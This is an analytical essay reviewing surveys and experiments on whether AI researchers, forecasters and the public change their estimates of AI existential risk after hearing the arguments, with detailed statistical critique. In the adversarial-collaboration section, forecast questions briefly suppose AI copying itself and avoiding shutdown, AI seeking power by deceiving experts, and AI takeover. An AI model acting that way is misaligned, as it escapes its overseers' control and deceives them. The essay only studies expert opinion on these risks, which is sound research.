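Grace replied in October 2025 to the UCL team's earlier report. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she answers the complaint that researchers can't predict the future by saying there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to speed up or restrain AI has to guess how much good and harm it will do, and Grace would rather it rely on many fairly well-informed guesses than on the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She argues that even rough guesses are a reason to investigate further.

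She also admits that it isn't entirely clear which bad outcomes her respondents have in mind. Some wrote in risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues. That is close to what the UCL team found. AI Impacts' respondents also rated the spread of false information as a bigger concern than a catastrophe caused by badly set goals. The UCL team and AI Impacts disagree more about which question is worth asking than about how researchers would answer.

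### Two response rates for one survey

Grace's other criticisms concern method. She gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for her own survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL rate as 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, because Grace and O'Donovan's team count different people.

| | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 18,459 |
| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (17.7%) |
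| Reached the end | 5,318 (5.3%) | about 14% |
| Included in the results | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (15%) |

The UCL team's 7.6% response rate follows a standard and legitimate definition that counts everyone who started the survey, but the findings come from the 4.3%. AI Impacts' response rate was more than twice as high on any of these definitions, perhaps partly because it paid participants $50 and the UCL team paid nothing. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, a similar survey of AI scientists had a response rate of 8%.

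Grace also objected that the team had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, had not chosen its population transparently and had reported no efforts to reduce or measure bias in who replied. The 2026 paper addresses some of these objections. It explains how the team found and selected authors, mentions two reminders, and says that the analysis used only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which presumably accounts for the 1,058 missing surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues concede that some self-selection was likely, but they don't compare the people who replied with those who didn't, as AI Impacts did. They call Grace's reply "interesting" in a footnote but don't answer it point by point.

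The low response rate could have made the 3.4% figure too low. If researchers who would name existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 6.6%. For it to be 25%, everyone else would have to have been more than nine times as likely to reply, which is hard to imagine. The broad count of 12% is more easily distorted, since the true share would be 25% if researchers outside that count were about 2.4 times as likely to reply as those in it.

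## Tests of whether hearing the arguments changes views

The most direct test of the learning explanation is to present the arguments to people and see whether their views change. Field's reading experiment seems to be the only randomised test with results from a sample of mostly AI researchers. Other researchers have studied the audience at a book talk, a group of forecasters and safety specialists, and members of the American public. People often became more concerned straight after reading or hearing a warning about AI, but usually not by much.

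### A five-minute reading

Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts. Russell's comment on Edge.org sets out the alignment problem. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is an influential warning, mostly about technologies other than AI. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* tells a vivid story about the near future. The baseline was a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI.

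Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Afterwards, they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. But Field couldn't show that the readings caused these changes. People reacted similarly to Aschenbrenner's dramatic story and the WIRED article.

Field takes the small changes as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews, and suggests that people may be defensive. The experiment was too small to support this. Only 87 people got past the reading into the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Ratings of the "overstated" statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. If people's ratings before and after correlated at 0.7, which is a guess, the standard deviation of the change would be

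1.19 × √[2 × (1 − 0.7)] ≈ 0.92

and the difference in average change between two texts would have a standard error of

0.92 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.28

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference was at least 0.78 points, or about 2.8 standard errors. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on this statement, so five minutes of reading would have had to close nearly half of that gap. If one reader in five had moved a single step towards concern, the average would have changed by 0.2 points, and the experiment would have had only about a one in nine chance of detecting it. Detecting a change that small reliably would take about 330 readers per text.

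The learning explanation makes its clearest prediction about people new to the ideas, and there were even fewer of those. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. If random assignment spread them evenly, only about seven of them were given Russell's explanation of it. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the learning explanation and equally weak evidence that experts resist persuasion.

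Readers also rated how plausible and convincing their text was, and Russell's scored highest. In the comments Field published, several readers objected to extrapolating from past trends. One compared it to predicting human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip. A reader could make that objection and still accept everything Russell says about badly chosen goals.

Comparing respondents in AI Impacts' 2023 data who had read Russell's passage with those who hadn't would be a far more sensitive test, because the groups are about 30 times as large. That comparison has not been published.

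### An hour at a book talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of Carlsmith's more pessimistic reviewers, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spoke with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions for 13 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares reported the audience's answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

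About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the questions beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The audience was mostly members of the public, with only eight academics among the 89. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

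People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

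Nine of the 15 relative newcomers moved up. If each moved up one 20-point range, that would account for the whole 12-point average increase. Someone whose real estimate rose only from 39% to 41% would also have moved up one range, so an individual's measured change can be much larger than the real one.

The learning explanation predicts the pattern by familiarity, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. It also predicts that people who knew the arguments well would arrive with higher estimates, but Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and estimates before the event. Afterwards the link was negative (−0.25), with less familiar people tending to be more worried.

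This result has several possible explanations. Talks like this one may raise estimates only temporarily. People who read further may find counterarguments that lower their estimates again. Or the newcomers may have been unusual, since someone who knows little about AI risk but spends an evening on a book with this title is probably already worried. That selection effect would hide a real link between familiarity and worry in the wider population.

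The familiarity ratings are also a little unreliable, because people gave them only after the talk. Someone who found the arguments new and alarming might decide that they had known only "a little" before. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

The rise itself is unlikely to be due to chance. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, 29 or more of the 35 changes would be upward less than one time in a thousand. The missing answers can't easily explain the rise either. If all 40 people who answered only the first survey had also answered the second and repeated their estimates, the average rise would still have been about 4.4 points.

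The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Little besides the talk is likely to have changed people's estimates within an hour, but the audience answered the question the second time just after listening to a speaker who plainly wanted them to worry. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have created social pressure, which the anonymous polling reduced but couldn't remove. Asking a second audience the same question before and after an equally gloomy talk about AI and jobs would have helped show how much of the rise came from the arguments about extinction.

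Attendees also grew more confident in their estimates, from an average of 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It is weak evidence, because a good speaker can temporarily raise an audience's confidence.

### Eight weeks of argument

A short reading or a single talk may be too little to change a considered opinion. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters argued for months without persuading each other much. At the end, the median expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that even this was too little discussion, because many participants had hardly met the arguments before and couldn't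 absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with more time and fewer people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

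The sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Each participant also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

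Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition left out futures in which people survive in large numbers but lose control to AI.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
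| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to react. A fourth member moved some probability from extinction to an AI "takeover", which the definition didn't count. Only one cited what sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

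### What the sceptics made of the arguments

The sceptics evidently knew the case for worry. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, they listed much the same ones. One sceptic, whom the paper calls Blake and whose own estimate was 0.2%, wrote when stating the other side's case that sceptics had "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern". Another, Eve, said the concerned group's point was that instrumental convergence is "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions".

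In discussion, the sceptics generally accepted that AI systems could develop dangerous drives but saw no good reason to think it likely. Some argued that deception and violence have downsides, so they might not be useful for most goals. This resembles Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence. A sceptic called Gus gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, but doubted that such a system was inevitable by 2100.

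The median answers to other questions show where the two groups parted.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
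| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The sceptics thought it would take much longer than the other group did for AI to overtake people in everything that matters, including robotics, and that killing everyone would remain hard. They also expected society to respond better to the danger. The two groups' estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were nearly the same. Many sceptics found even their own estimates worrying. Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

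They also disagreed about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A clearer explanation of an argument may do little to persuade someone who distrusts that kind of argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move the sceptics more than theory had, but the individual forecasts suggest that one demonstration wouldn't move them far. For the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, the report gives the answers of a typical participant from each group. If evaluators found these abilities, Flint, the sceptic, would have raised their catastrophe estimate from 1.1% to 1.3%, and Riley, the concerned participant, from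 30% to 35%. Blake would have gone from 0.20% to 0.22% after a clear example of a large model seeking power by deceiving human experts. No single question about events before 2030 explained more than about a tenth of the disagreement between the groups.

### What it means that the sceptics barely moved

These forecasters spent 80 hours with the material and could explain it, so their low estimates can't be due to never having heard the arguments. If the learning explanation is taken to mean that anyone who understands the case will come to share the worry, it is wrong, at least for a minority of careful forecasters.

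The result is weaker evidence about how a typical machine-learning researcher would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited sceptics whose estimates had stayed below 1% in the earlier tournament, after months of exposure to people who disagreed, so the sceptic group excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. Most of the sceptics were also superforecasters, who may trust past rates of change more than AI researchers do.

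Someone with a very low estimate should think it unlikely that they will come to a much higher one. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance that eight weeks of study would bring them to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%. To be consistent, they can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above. An outsider who thinks the sceptic has missed something can still expect a larger change, and would have been disappointed by the result.

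Unexpectedly, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds about AI risk by 2030, which gives some support to the selection explanation. People might follow their friends for social reasons, though Rosenberg and colleagues think they would more likely take their friends' change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. In both cases, a researcher's estimate depends partly on whose judgement they trust, and people learn about alignment from some of the same colleagues.

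Opponents who work together commonly change their views only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had taken part in such projects in other fields reported whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and roughly 41% said it was complicated. Several said that both theories had become more precise. A catastrophe estimate would not show this progress, because someone can understand the disagreement much better and still give the same number.

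### Experiments on the public

Larger experiments since 2024 have tested members of the American public, who probably have less settled views on AI than the people who build it. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (September 2024), participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, and estimated it again. The median first estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%.

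In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 points. The difference between the numbers who raised and lowered their estimates could plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The poll introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI could contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, even though it was the third worst at raising estimates. If people can find an irrelevant paragraph more convincing than most real arguments, a high rating is poor evidence that the reader followed the reasoning. This result also casts doubt on the ratings that Field collected for his four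 texts, though AI experts presumably read more carefully than people filling in a quick online poll.

Arguments about human activity getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or speed, raised estimates more than arguments about AI systems with bad goals. An argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising them. A commenter pointed out that this argument included an expert estimate of about a 5% chance of extinction, which is below the median participant's initial estimate and might have pulled estimates down. With only about 45 people per argument, though, the ranking could easily change in another poll.

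In an earlier round, about 40 people read each argument with counterarguments below it, and 21 lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the changes were upward overall. Members of the public seem to shift towards whichever side the text supports, so results from one-sided text are likely to overstate what they would conclude after hearing a debate.

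Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little immediate effect. But they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the change in confidence was strong, as the data were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not.

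The result was inconclusive for agreement that people may lose control of AI, the measure closest to the alignment problem. Its questions included whether people might be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading, which stops people from repeating their earlier answers but makes a change harder to measure if one set is easier to agree with. So a frightening text can lower people's opinion of AI without clearly changing what they think about control.

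Hou and colleagues assigned everyone at random, so the 718 people who read neutral texts about AI could serve as a comparison group for those who read the Doomsday packet. The published analysis of the packet only compares its readers' views before and after reading it. The data are public, so someone else could compare the two groups.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. The researchers work on campaigns and want stronger regulation, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger. But the result is poor evidence about people's estimates of catastrophic risk, because a person can believe a warning about extinction without acting on it.

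Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a version of the selection explanation, in which people in AI safety can engage with warnings of death and stay effective, while most people push such thoughts away. If that is right, the researchers who were once moved by these arguments are a bad guide to how their colleagues will react. The message test didn't compare the two groups, so the explanation remains a guess.

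### A lasting change or a polite answer

A demand effect occurs when people give the answer that a study's organisers seem to want. The decoy about music helps to separate this from a real change of mind, because it creates the same expectation as a real argument without giving a reason to worry. The WIRED article in Field's experiment separates the two less well, because it isn't framed as a warning about catastrophe.

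Measuring views again later is another way to distinguish persuasion from politeness towards a speaker. Politeness should fade within weeks, whereas someone persuaded by an argument might keep the new view. Gates followed up the 2022 interviewees months later but had no comparison group. Field's experiment, the Harvard event and the two experiments on the public did not measure views again later.

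*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a conversation with an AI system durably and substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The system used evidence chosen to answer each person's own reasons. Gates's interviews had some of this back-and-forth, but a fixed text like Russell's can't respond to a reader who thinks that testing will catch every fault. Lasting change may be harder to achieve on AI risk. A conspiracy theorist can be wrong about a checkable fact, whereas the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration mostly disputed how far to trust theoretical arguments about things that haven't happened yet.

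A convincing test would randomly assign AI researchers to read either the alignment argument, with the main objections and replies, or an equally alarming text about another danger from AI. Three months later, a different team would ask for their catastrophe estimates in a survey with no visible link to the reading. If estimates have a standard deviation of 23 points and people's answers three months apart correlate at 0.8, detecting an average difference of three points would take about 370 people per group. If half of the participants dropped out, the study would need to start with roughly 1,500, a little over half the number who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey.
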